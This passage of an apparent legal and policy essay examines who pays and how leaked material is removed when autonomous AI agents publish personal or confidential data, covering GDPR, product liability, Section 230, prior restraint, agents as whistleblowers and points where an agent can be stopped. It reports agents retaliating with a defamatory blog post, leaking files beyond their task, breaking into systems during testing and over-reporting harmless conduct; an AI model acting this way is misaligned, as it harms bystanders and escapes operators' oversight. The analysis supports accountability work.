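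The full amount may be small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over personal data. At that rate the employees would receive €14,000 in total, though those whose sick notes leaked could reasonably ask for more. Regulators can also fine a company that fails to secure data or give notice of a breach up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a consultant who works alone would face a far smaller fine.

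Hobbyists are not automatically exempt. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply the equivalent exemption in an earlier law to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page. A hobbyist whose agent blogs about named people is in much the same position.

### The employer and the supervisor with no control

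When the operator is an employee, the employer is usually liable too. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Its best defence is that the employee had a private motive. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court cleared the supermarket chain Morrisons of vicarious liability for an auditor who had posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. The engineers in Glow's report on leaked screenshots had no grudge. Their agents published the images so that colleagues could review code, and the employers would probably not escape liability just because many of the images went to personal GitHub accounts.

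Vicarious liability requires a human employee who was at fault. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, predicts that courts will analyse AI agents partly through agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, but will not treat the agents as legal persons. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classifies a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

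If a payroll clerk carelessly posts a personnel file, the employer is liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the employees named in the file have to show that some human was careless. An employer could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent. To close this gap, Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts treat a company's algorithms as its employees when deciding what the company is liable for. This seems sensible for agents that do a clerk's job, and it would not require treating the agent as a person.

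People looking for a human at fault may also blame the wrong one. The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

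In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

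An employee who approves an agent's requests all day has a similar job, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed how rarely such employees notice a dangerous one. AB 316 may make companies more likely to blame them, because a company that can no longer blame its AI can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault. A developer could use the employee's click on "approve" to reduce its own share of the liability. The employer would normally still have to pay the victim, but it could dismiss the employee.

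Before blaming a supervisor, a court should ask whether they could see what the agent was about to publish, had time to read it, and could refuse without being punished for delaying work. This test would not excuse the payroll consultant, who went to bed under an arrangement he had chosen himself.

### The developer and the model provider

To win a negligence claim against a developer, the employees would have to prove that it owed a duty of care to strangers, that its model or safeguards fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the leak. Whether AI companies have such a duty "remains unsettled", according to Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whom Eastland quotes. The developer's best defence is that the operator chose the permissions. This is a good defence for the payroll leak, but it would be weaker if the developer already knew that its agents tended to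 look for a public website whenever an upload failed.

Contracts may also move the loss to the customer. ActuIA's French article *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses an AI agent causes. But such terms bind only the customers who accepted them, so they would not stop a claim by people whose data an agent had leaked.

A developer that runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026, has no customer to blame, and neither does a company that presents a model's output to the public as its own. Most decided and pending cases on harmful AI output involve the second kind of company.

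| Case | Status | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | OpenAI won in May 2025 | Warnings and a sceptical reader can defeat a libel claim |
| Munich publishers v. Google (Germany) | Interim order against Google, May 2026 | A company can be directly liable for text its AI composes |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Pending; survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 | A claim can go forward before anyone proves intent |

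In the first case, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen the product's warnings about errors, doubted the story and soon found it was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice. OpenAI's defence would be weak for an article that an agent posts on a public blog, because readers see no warning and may not know that a machine wrote it.

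The German court took a stricter view. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two Munich publishers with subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect interferer, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious infringement. The court treated Google as a direct interferer because an overview rearranges its sources into a new account and contains assertions that appear in none of them. It also rejected the argument that users could check for themselves. Google repeated that argument after the ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

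PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also ruled against Google because the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. This practical reason for holding somebody liable applies even more strongly to an agent whose operator nobody can find. The order bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not award the publishers damages.

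Vetrugno concludes from this and three other German rulings that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. That is too confident for now, because the Munich order is interim, the rulings apply different laws, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet to decide an appeal in one of the other cases. The reasoning also doesn't obviously apply to a model provider whose customer runs the blog, since Google both controlled the system and showed its answers under its own name. Rathbun's operator, who gave an agent a blog and told it to write there, resembles Google more than the model providers do.

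Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google because he says its former chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July a Delaware judge let the case proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and part of his evidence is his claim that the chatbot told him so.

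Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. The judge also found it sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence, because nobody yet fully understands what information such a tool can have about its own programming. A model's statements about its own origins are unreliable, so the claim will probably need support from Google's internal records. The ruling lets Starbuck look for that support, and a claimant like him might otherwise have had no way to investigate what the company knew. He brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

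### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends this to software, including AI that people use over the internet. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985.

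Several of its provisions seem well suited to agents. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, and listing warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the defendant refuses. This would partly solve the problem that the logs belong to the defendant.

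None of this helps much with a leak, because Article 6 of the directive allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, distinguish leaked data from destroyed data and state that privacy infringements and purely financial losses should not trigger liability by themselves. The employees therefore could not claim merely because their salaries are public. Article 6 doesn't list reputational harm either, so the warehouse manager could not claim for damage to his reputation.

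A narrow claim is still possible because the directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury. An employee who developed a diagnosed illness after the leak could argue that a defective agent caused it, although proving the connection would be difficult. The client could not claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It also does not cover free and open-source software that people develop outside a business. This may exclude the agent program the consultant installed, but not the commercial model he paid for.

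In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for liability rules to return. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI. It does not give the employees a general right to damages, so Kokalari's answer does not address the people the dropped proposal concerned. For now, victims of a leak in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and national law.

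### The platform

Platforms have the best legal protection. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts carriers such as phone companies, which are not liable for what people say over their lines, with publishers such as newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. Websites that display other people's posts fall between the two. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over material that somebody else supplied, so a claimant would have to show that the platform helped to create it. In the EU, a host is generally liable only if it knows about illegal material and fails to act promptly.

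An agent's post probably counts as its operator's material for this purpose, so the code-sharing site would have a good defence against a claim over the payroll file. A platform whose own AI wrote the post would be much more exposed to liability, as Google was in Munich.

Personal data may be an exception. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian advertising site, offering a woman's sexual services with her photographs and phone number. The court held that the site was itself a controller of the data and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond advertising sites. If it applied to code-sharing sites, they might have to check every upload for sick notes before anyone complained, which would be very hard.

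### Criminal computer-misuse law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Several AI companies have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Tucker (2026) then collected the views of officials and former prosecutors on whether anyone could face charges, in a September report for the Associated Press, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

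Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the intrusions. The statute refers repeatedly to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally", and nothing suggests that the companies told their agents to enter other networks. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he thinks it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company. But Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section for federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors might decide to make an example of one.

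FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and should not punish those who lawfully built something that a criminal later altered. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised only to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation by the time of the report.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. This is a good argument for civil liability, but it doesn't show that somebody knowingly broke into a computer. That is probably why the law professor Gabriel Weil worries that an agent might do something a person would go to prison for, while existing law holds nobody responsible. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent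 blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his warning.

Most leaks also fall outside the statute because they involve no hacking. The payroll agent opened the client's files with a valid login, and Rathbun posted on its own blog. Neither act was unauthorised access, and better proof of intent would not change that. The statute becomes relevant when an agent breaks into a system to obtain what it publishes. Even then, prosecutors need evidence of what a person knew, such as evidence that an operator learned their agent was breaking into systems and left it running.

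### Who pays when the operator is anonymous or has no money

Even someone with a strong claim will recover nothing if the operator cannot be found or cannot pay. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the central dispute about reform is whether companies should pay only if they failed to take reasonable precautions, or should be strictly liable, meaning they pay however careful they were. A legislature could also require operators to buy insurance.

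An example with invented figures shows how fault-based liability differs from strict liability. Suppose a leak would cost the employees $50,000 and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, so the expected loss is $1,000. A safeguard costing $200 a year reduces the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $250. Because the safeguard costs less than the $750 it saves, an operator who does not use it is probably negligent and has to pay for a leak. An operator who uses it is not negligent, so the employees bear the loss if a leak happens anyway. Under strict liability, the operator would pay in both cases. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

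| Rule | Operator known and able to pay | Operator known, no money | Operator anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Operator if careless, otherwise the victim | Victim, unless another party was also at fault | Victim, unless another party was also at fault |
| Strict liability for operators | Operator | Victim | Victim |
| Strict liability for developers | Developer, which may try to recover from the operator | Developer | Developer, if anyone can tell whose model it was |
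| Compulsory insurance for operators | Insurer | Insurer, up to the policy's limit | Victim, unless a fund covers untraced agents |

Strict liability for operators therefore helps victims only when the operator is known and has money. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compares agents with farm animals, whose owners often have to pay for damage the animals do, even if the owners didn't intend it. It adds that companies couldn't avoid the rule by using open-source models, because whoever deploys the model stays liable. That is correct in law, but a farm animal's owner is usually easier to identify than an agent's operator.

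Making developers strictly liable gives victims a defendant who is easier to find and usually richer than the operator. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describe pending US bills that would make it easier to hold developers liable. But a developer would pay for carelessness it could not see, such as the consultant's decision to give his agent a public account, and would pass the cost on to careful and careless customers alike. Strict liability would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because victims may be unable to prove which model an agent used, and a small developer may have no more money than the operator.

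Compulsory insurance is the best way to cover damages that an operator cannot pay. It works for cars partly because police can check for it. For agents, a model provider or host would have to do the checking, and someone running an open-weight model at home could avoid both. Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover, and Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that they were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies. An operator who relies on an ordinary business policy should check whether it still covers what an agent publishes.

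None of these rules reliably covers an operator who stays anonymous. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on harm from autonomous AI, recommends studying how several approaches to liability could work together. A fund like those that compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers would be a useful addition. The Product Liability Directive allows national compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers, so a fund for leaks would need a separate law. Model providers could pay into the fund through a small charge on each account. Paying customers would then fund compensation for victims of people who run open-weight models at home and contribute nothing, much as insured drivers already do for victims of uninsured drivers.

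## Removing the published information, and when publication is protected

A claim for damages can take years, and the 140 employees in the payroll case want the file offline today. They can ask the consultant to delete it, complain to the code-sharing site under its own rules, send a notice that the law requires somebody to answer, or ask a court for an order. They don't have to wait for one request to fail before trying another. But they should first save a copy of the page, because a successful request may destroy the evidence of who posted the file.

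| Route | Who decides | How fast | What the person must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the operator | The operator | Minutes, if the operator answers | Nothing |
| Platform's own rules | The platform's staff or software | No legal deadline | That the material breaks the site's rules |
| GDPR erasure request | The controller, then a regulator or court | An answer within one month, or three in complex cases | Who they are, and a ground for erasure |
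| EU Digital Services Act notice | The host | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | Where the material is and why it is illegal |
| US TAKE IT DOWN request | The platform | 48 hours | That it is an intimate image published without consent |
| Court order | A judge | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final one | A good legal claim, and harm that money would not repair |

### The operator and the platform

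Asking the operator is usually the fastest way to get the information removed, since the owner of an account can delete a file without anyone else's agreement, but some operators don't respond. The agent MJ Rathbun published an apology after attacking Scott Shambaugh, yet the original article stayed online. The Shamblog cites this as a sign that no operator was present. A victim could write to the agent, but that is risky with one like Rathbun, which produced the attack after an ordinary refusal.

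Deleting a file from a code-sharing site may not be enough, because these sites keep earlier versions of a project. Deleting the personnel file only creates a new version without it, and anyone can still open the old one. The employees should ask the consultant to delete the whole repository or erase the file from its history. They should also ask the site about copies in other users' accounts.

If the consultant doesn't take the file down, the site's staff can. Most large sites forbid users to post other people's passwords or private details, so the employees need only show the site that the file breaks those rules. Staff will probably act quickly on a list of home addresses. A complaint like Shambaugh's is harder to judge, because staff can't easily tell harassment from harsh criticism. American law leaves the choice almost entirely to the platform, since Section 230 protects it whether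 it leaves a post up or removes it in good faith as objectionable.

### Legal notices in the European Union

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a controller erase their personal data. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the grounds. They include that the controller no longer needs the data and that somebody has used it unlawfully, which is the ground the employees would choose. The controller must erase the data without undue delay. *Chapter III*, published by Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, gives the controller one month to tell the person what it has done, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. The answer to a request received on 1 December might therefore not be due until 1 March. That is far too slow for a home address on a public website, so the request is more useful as a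 basis for complaining to the regulator than as an emergency measure.

According to the law firm CMS, the duty to erase data applies only within the EU, and a controller can refuse if it needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information. A controller that has made data public must also tell others who hold copies, including at least the biggest search engines, about the erasure request. This duty to notify can extend worldwide.

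A person can also ask a search engine directly to remove links. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that searches for his name led to a twelve-year-old newspaper notice. The EU's Court of Justice held that search engines must remove such links under certain conditions, even if the page is lawful. As Perez points out, one request can then limit access to material on many sites, but the search company has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest.

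The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal material, so the client could also use it to request removal of its commission formula. Under Article 16, anyone can send a host a notice giving the exact web address, the reasons the material is illegal, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host must decide diligently and without delay. If the notice makes the illegality clear to a careful host without detailed legal analysis, the host can no longer say it didn't know, and it risks liability if it leaves the material up. Published sick notes probably meet that standard, but the letter accusing the warehouse manager of theft may not, because the host can't know whether he stole anything.

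### Legal notices in the United States

American law has a much shorter deadline for intimate images. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act against platforms on 19 May 2026, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A platform that receives a valid request must remove an intimate photo or video, including a fake made with AI, within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to its publication. The request needs a signature, enough detail to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact information. According to the FTC, the person doesn't need an account on the platform and doesn't have to report every duplicate, because the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Each violation can cost the platform $53,088. Whoever posted the image can face criminal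 penalties, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes.

The act encourages platforms to remove images when in doubt. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image, but according to an article on Mondaq, it is not liable for removing one in good faith, even if the image later proves lawful. This incentive is reasonable for intimate images, which rarely inform the public, but it would be a dangerous model for leaked documents.

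The act doesn't help the payroll employees, because the file contains no intimate images. For most other material, an American platform can ignore a complaint, because courts have held since the 1990s that Section 230 protects a platform even after someone has notified it. Copyright is the main exception. A company whose agent published screenshots of its own software could probably send a copyright notice, and the host would have to remove the images promptly to keep its legal protection. The employees couldn't send one, because they don't own the copyright in their employer's records.

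### Section 230 and text written by AI

Section 230 protects a platform only for material that someone else provided, and courts have not settled who counts as the provider when an AI writes it. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, as saying in 2023 that it would not protect a company whose chatbot creates illegal content. His view carries some weight but does not bind courts.

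Two rulings from March 2026 show that a Section 230 defence can depend on what the AI did. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes lawsuits against Meta over fraudulent Facebook adverts for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the defence because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write the adverts. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defence because the claimants had complained mainly about how Facebook's algorithms spread the adverts. The *Bouck* claimants later lost because the court found that federal securities law overrode their claims.

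*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the court assumed the claimants' allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage, and that its ruling doesn't bind other courts. But the ruling fits a pattern in the same federal district. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts it with a 2024 decision that X, formerly Twitter, kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. Under these rulings, a platform can use AI to decide which posts to show but may lose protection if its AI changes their content.

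This dispute won't help the victims of most leaks by agents. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* says the section clearly protects platforms when users repost AI-written falsehoods, but that it is unclear whether it protects the AI's developer. The article about Shambaugh was already written when Rathbun uploaded it through GitHub, so GitHub was in much the same position as a site where users repost such text. The answer might differ if the platform supplied the agent. GitHub sells its own coding assistant, Copilot, and if that product wrote and published a damaging post, GitHub could not so easily call the post somebody else's and would have a reason to take a removal request seriously.

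### Court orders

A court order can bind people who ignore requests, and the claimant doesn't always need to know their names. Perez describes an English case from 2011, *AMP v Persons Unknown*, in which a woman lost a phone containing intimate photographs. The High Court kept her name secret and ordered unidentified people to stop distributing the pictures. An employee could seek a similar order without knowing who operates an agent, but someone would still have to deliver the order to a person or company able to act on it.

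To get an emergency order from an American federal court, a claimant has to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Even if the court grants the order, it may not bind the platform. In 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled that Section 230 protected Yelp, a review site, from an order to remove reviews. A lower court had found the reviews defamatory in a case to which Yelp was not a party. Some platforms remove material voluntarily when they see such a judgment.

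Courts also disagree about whether an order to remove search results can apply worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld such an order against Google in 2017, while the EU's Court of Justice declined in 2019 to require worldwide removal of personal data from searches. If an employee wins in Europe, the links may therefore still appear in searches made elsewhere.

### Copies and lost evidence

Fast removal can still come too late. In the Romanian case about a false advertisement for sexual services, the site took the advertisement down about an hour after the woman complained. Other sites had already copied it by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*. The lawsuit did not remove those copies. The first Romanian court awarded her €7,000 from the site's owner, and an appeal court reversed the award before the case reached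 the EU's judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

Each request or order binds only certain people, while anyone can download a public file. Automated programs also collect web pages for search engines, archives and AI training. Perez describes an FTC case against Everalbum, a photo app company that trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting the pictures would have left the company with the model, so the FTC ordered it to delete both. Outsiders can't readily confirm that a model has been deleted, and the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement. If a developer had trained a model on the payroll file, the employees would face the same difficulty, and they might never learn about the training.

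Platforms can block some copies with hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Identical files have the same hash, so a platform can store the hash of a deleted image and refuse any upload that matches it. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes so that others can block the image too. Changing a single pixel changes an ordinary hash, though some services use versions that tolerate small changes to an image. Even these wouldn't catch confidential figures that an agent had put into its own words, as agents did in Cyberhaven's test.

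Removal is still worthwhile when copies exist, because fewer people will then see the material. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept in force an order protecting a person's private life, even though foreign media and websites had already published the story. The court accepted that further publication would cause more intrusion and distress. This reasoning applies well to sick notes but poorly to trade secrets, since a formula that competitors have already read is no longer secret.

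Removal can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep Rathbun's account as a public record. If GitHub had deleted it after the first complaint, he might never have been able to reconstruct the agent's 59-hour run. As the victim, Shambaugh could decide that keeping the attack online was worth the harm to him, but the payroll employees would be unlikely to agree to keep their addresses online.

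In their case, the site should hide the file from the public and keep a sealed copy with the account's records. Article 18 of the GDPR allows this by letting people whose data was used unlawfully ask the controller to restrict its use instead of erasing it. The employees should make this request in writing and save the web address, the account name, the time and the file's hash. The hash can later prove that another copy is the same document. They can't count on AI law to require any of this, because Perez examined forty AI laws and policy documents and found that none fully explains what must be preserved when somebody stops an AI system.

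### Prior restraint and truthful leaks

The same procedures can suppress information that the public needs. Suppose an agent publishes a board paper showing that a carmaker knew its brakes were defective. The company could call the paper a trade secret, claim copyright in it, or ask for erasure because it names employees.

In the United States, the main obstacle to a court order would be the rule against prior restraint. A prior restraint is an official ban on publishing something, rather than a penalty afterwards. In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, holding that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not justified this one.

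The justices in the majority gave different reasons. Hugo Black thought that courts could never stop the publication of news. William Douglas also pointed out that the papers were history, with nothing later than 1968, and that many copies already existed. The decision therefore leaves open whether a court could block the publication of a more dangerous secret, such as the current position of troops. An agent with access to military files might publish such a secret.

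The rule restrains courts and governments, so GitHub can delete the board paper under its own policies without raising a constitutional question. The rule also doesn't prevent a court from awarding damages after publication, or from ordering the removal of a statement that a trial has shown to be false and defamatory. But an order to take a document offline before the judge has decided whether publishing it was lawful comes close to the kind of order the newspapers fought in 1971.

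A later case protects some publishers from damages as well. During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials, and a radio host, Frederick Vopper, broadcast the tape. In *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the officials could not recover damages from Vopper because he had played no part in the recording and had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public matter. The court thought the normal way to discourage illegal recording was to punish the person who did it.

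The vote in *Bartnicki* was 6–3 (PBS, 2001), but two of the six, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined only on narrow grounds. Breyer stressed that the tape included a threat of physical harm to others. Without those two votes there would have been no majority, so the decision doesn't give a general right to publish stolen information.

A newspaper that finds the carmaker's board paper on a public page would have a good argument under *Bartnicki* for publishing it, but the agent's operator would have a weaker one. If the agent broke into the company's computers, the operator can hardly claim to have innocently received material that someone else stole, because the law treats the agent as the operator's tool. If the agent had permission to read the paper, the operator may still have broken a promise of confidentiality. No newspaper could use *Bartnicki* to justify printing the payroll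 employees' sick notes, because they are not a matter of public concern.

### The WikiLeaks domain case

In February 2008 the Swiss bank Julius Baer and its Cayman Islands affiliate sued WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, over papers about the bank's clients. They also sued Dynadot, the company through which WikiLeaks had registered its web address. Nobody appeared for WikiLeaks at the first hearing. Dynadot settled with the banks and agreed to lock the address wikileaks.org, and the court approved this nine days after the lawsuit began. The lock made the whole site unreachable at its main address, although the banks had listed only 14 documents. The same day, the court also issued a restraining order, *Bank Julius Baer & Co. Ltd. et al v. Wikileaks et al* (2008), which covered internal bank documents whether or not they were authentic and applied even to outsiders who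 received notice of it.

Two weeks later the judge reversed himself. By then, media and civil liberties groups had sent him arguments, and the owner of the address had appeared through a lawyer. In *Bank Julius Baer & Co. Ltd v. WikiLeaks* (2008), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave several reasons for cancelling the order:

- The court might have no power to hear the case, since the banks were foreign and so was the owner of the address.
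- The order might violate the public's right to receive information.
- It had not worked, because copies of the site in other countries carried the documents and the publicity had drawn more attention to them.
- A narrower order might be enough, such as one requiring WikiLeaks to black out the clients' identifying details.

The banks then moved to drop the case, according to the Digital Media Law Project (2008).

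The judge did not resolve the free-speech question, and his doubts about jurisdiction might have ended the case on their own, so the decision is more useful as a warning about procedure than as a free-speech precedent. He explained that he had approved the broad order partly because nobody appeared for WikiLeaks. The same thing would happen with an ownerless agent, or one whose operator stays hidden. The harmed party would ask for removal, and a host or registrar with nothing to gain from contesting the request would agree. A court in that position should invite a press or civil liberties group to argue the other side before issuing more than a brief emergency order. It should also consider removing only the particular document, or the names in it, before considering action against the whole site.

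### Whether the protection survives when the publisher is an AI

If free-speech protection belongs only to speakers, material that an agent publishes by itself may not be protected. An operator could claim the material as their own speech, but Rathbun's operator says they neither ordered nor read the attack on Shambaugh, and an ownerless agent has no operator to make the claim.

The public's right to receive information doesn't depend on a speaker in the same way. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. The Pentagon Papers opinions also rely heavily on readers' interests. Black wrote that the press was to serve "the governed, not the governors".

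Courts don't always side with readers, however. In 1972 American professors argued that they had a right to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to let into the country. The Supreme Court recognised their interest but let the refusal stand because the government had given a legitimate reason. A court might likewise recognise a right to read what an agent leaked but still override that right.

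Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to AI. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that some AI output might have neither free-speech protection nor immunity under Section 230.

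The right to receive information is the better basis for protecting what an agent publishes. A true document about defective brakes is equally useful to drivers whether a person or an agent posted it, and a court can protect access to it without giving the agent any rights. This basis also gives a court reason to ask whether a document is genuine and whether it concerns a public matter, which the payroll file does not. Even if the document is protected, the operator could still have to pay for a break-in or a broken promise. *Bartnicki* supports treating publication separately from how the information was obtained, since it protected the broadcast while leaving the illegal recording punishable.

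### Whether to treat an agent as a whistleblower

Whistleblower laws protect information, and they also protect people from dismissal and other retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive, for example, covers natural persons who learn of wrongdoing through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It generally expects them to report to their employer or an authority before going public, unless there is an urgent danger or reporting would be pointless. An AI agent that reports wrongdoing isn't a natural person and has no job to lose, so the question is whether its disclosure should have similar protection from removal and its operator similar protection from liability.

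The best argument for protection is that agents are taking over work that used to let employees notice wrongdoing. If an agent runs all the carmaker's brake tests, it may be the only one to see the failures. A company that could delete whatever its agents disclosed, and sue anyone who passed it on, could easily avoid whistleblowers.

There are reasons to be cautious, though. A human whistleblower usually risks a career, which discourages frivolous reports, but an agent faces no such deterrent and can send thousands of reports. In simulations, some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless. A competitor could also plant false documents where a company's agent would find them. An operator who wanted to leak secrets could set up an agent to do it and call the result whistleblowing.

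Agents that publish whole collections of documents would also harm bystanders. Alexa O'Brien's *Journalism in armed and 'silent warfare'* (2020) argues that raw documents can mislead readers unless someone checks them and adds context. It cites a 2016 Associated Press finding that WikiLeaks had published personal information about hundreds of people, including sick children and rape victims. A journalist with the brake documents could remove the names of injured drivers before publishing. Today's agents have often included confidential material even when they recognised it as confidential.

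An agent's disclosure should therefore be treated as a tip to be checked. Operators could give agents a confidential channel to a compliance officer, or to a regulator when the company's leaders are involved, and block them from publishing the evidence themselves. An employee who passes the evidence on should have the same protection as any other whistleblower, even if an AI coached them, as Claude did in the simulation about a failed safety test. If an agent publishes anyway, the platform could hide private individuals' details at once and leave the rest online while a court or regulator decides whether the public needs it.

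## Where an agent can be stopped

Taking the payroll file offline does not stop the agent that posted it. Several people and companies can interrupt the agent, but each controls only part of what it runs on. Perez lists six places where someone could stop an agent: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the electricity supply. Stopping the agent at one of these places may not stop work at the others.

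An agent can be stopped at the model or at the program that runs it, which are separate. The model only produces text. When it writes an instruction to upload a file, the program, which is ordinary software, has to carry it out using an account it can log in to. If the provider stops the model from answering, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator stops the program, the model remains available to everyone else, including a second copy of the same agent.

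### The stop points

| Stop point | Who controls it | Speed once they act | What may keep running | What else it disrupts | What to save first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the program | Operator | Seconds | Scheduled restarts, other copies | Half-finished work | Logs, instruction files, scheduled commands |
| Cancel the model access key | Model provider or operator | Usually minutes | The program, perhaps with another model | Other work that uses the key | Records of requests and answers |
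| Suspend the server | Host | Usually minutes | Copies on other machines | Everything else on the server | A copy of the disk and, if possible, the memory |
| Close accounts | Each platform | Usually minutes | Everything outside that platform | Legitimate projects in the account | Posts, times and login records |
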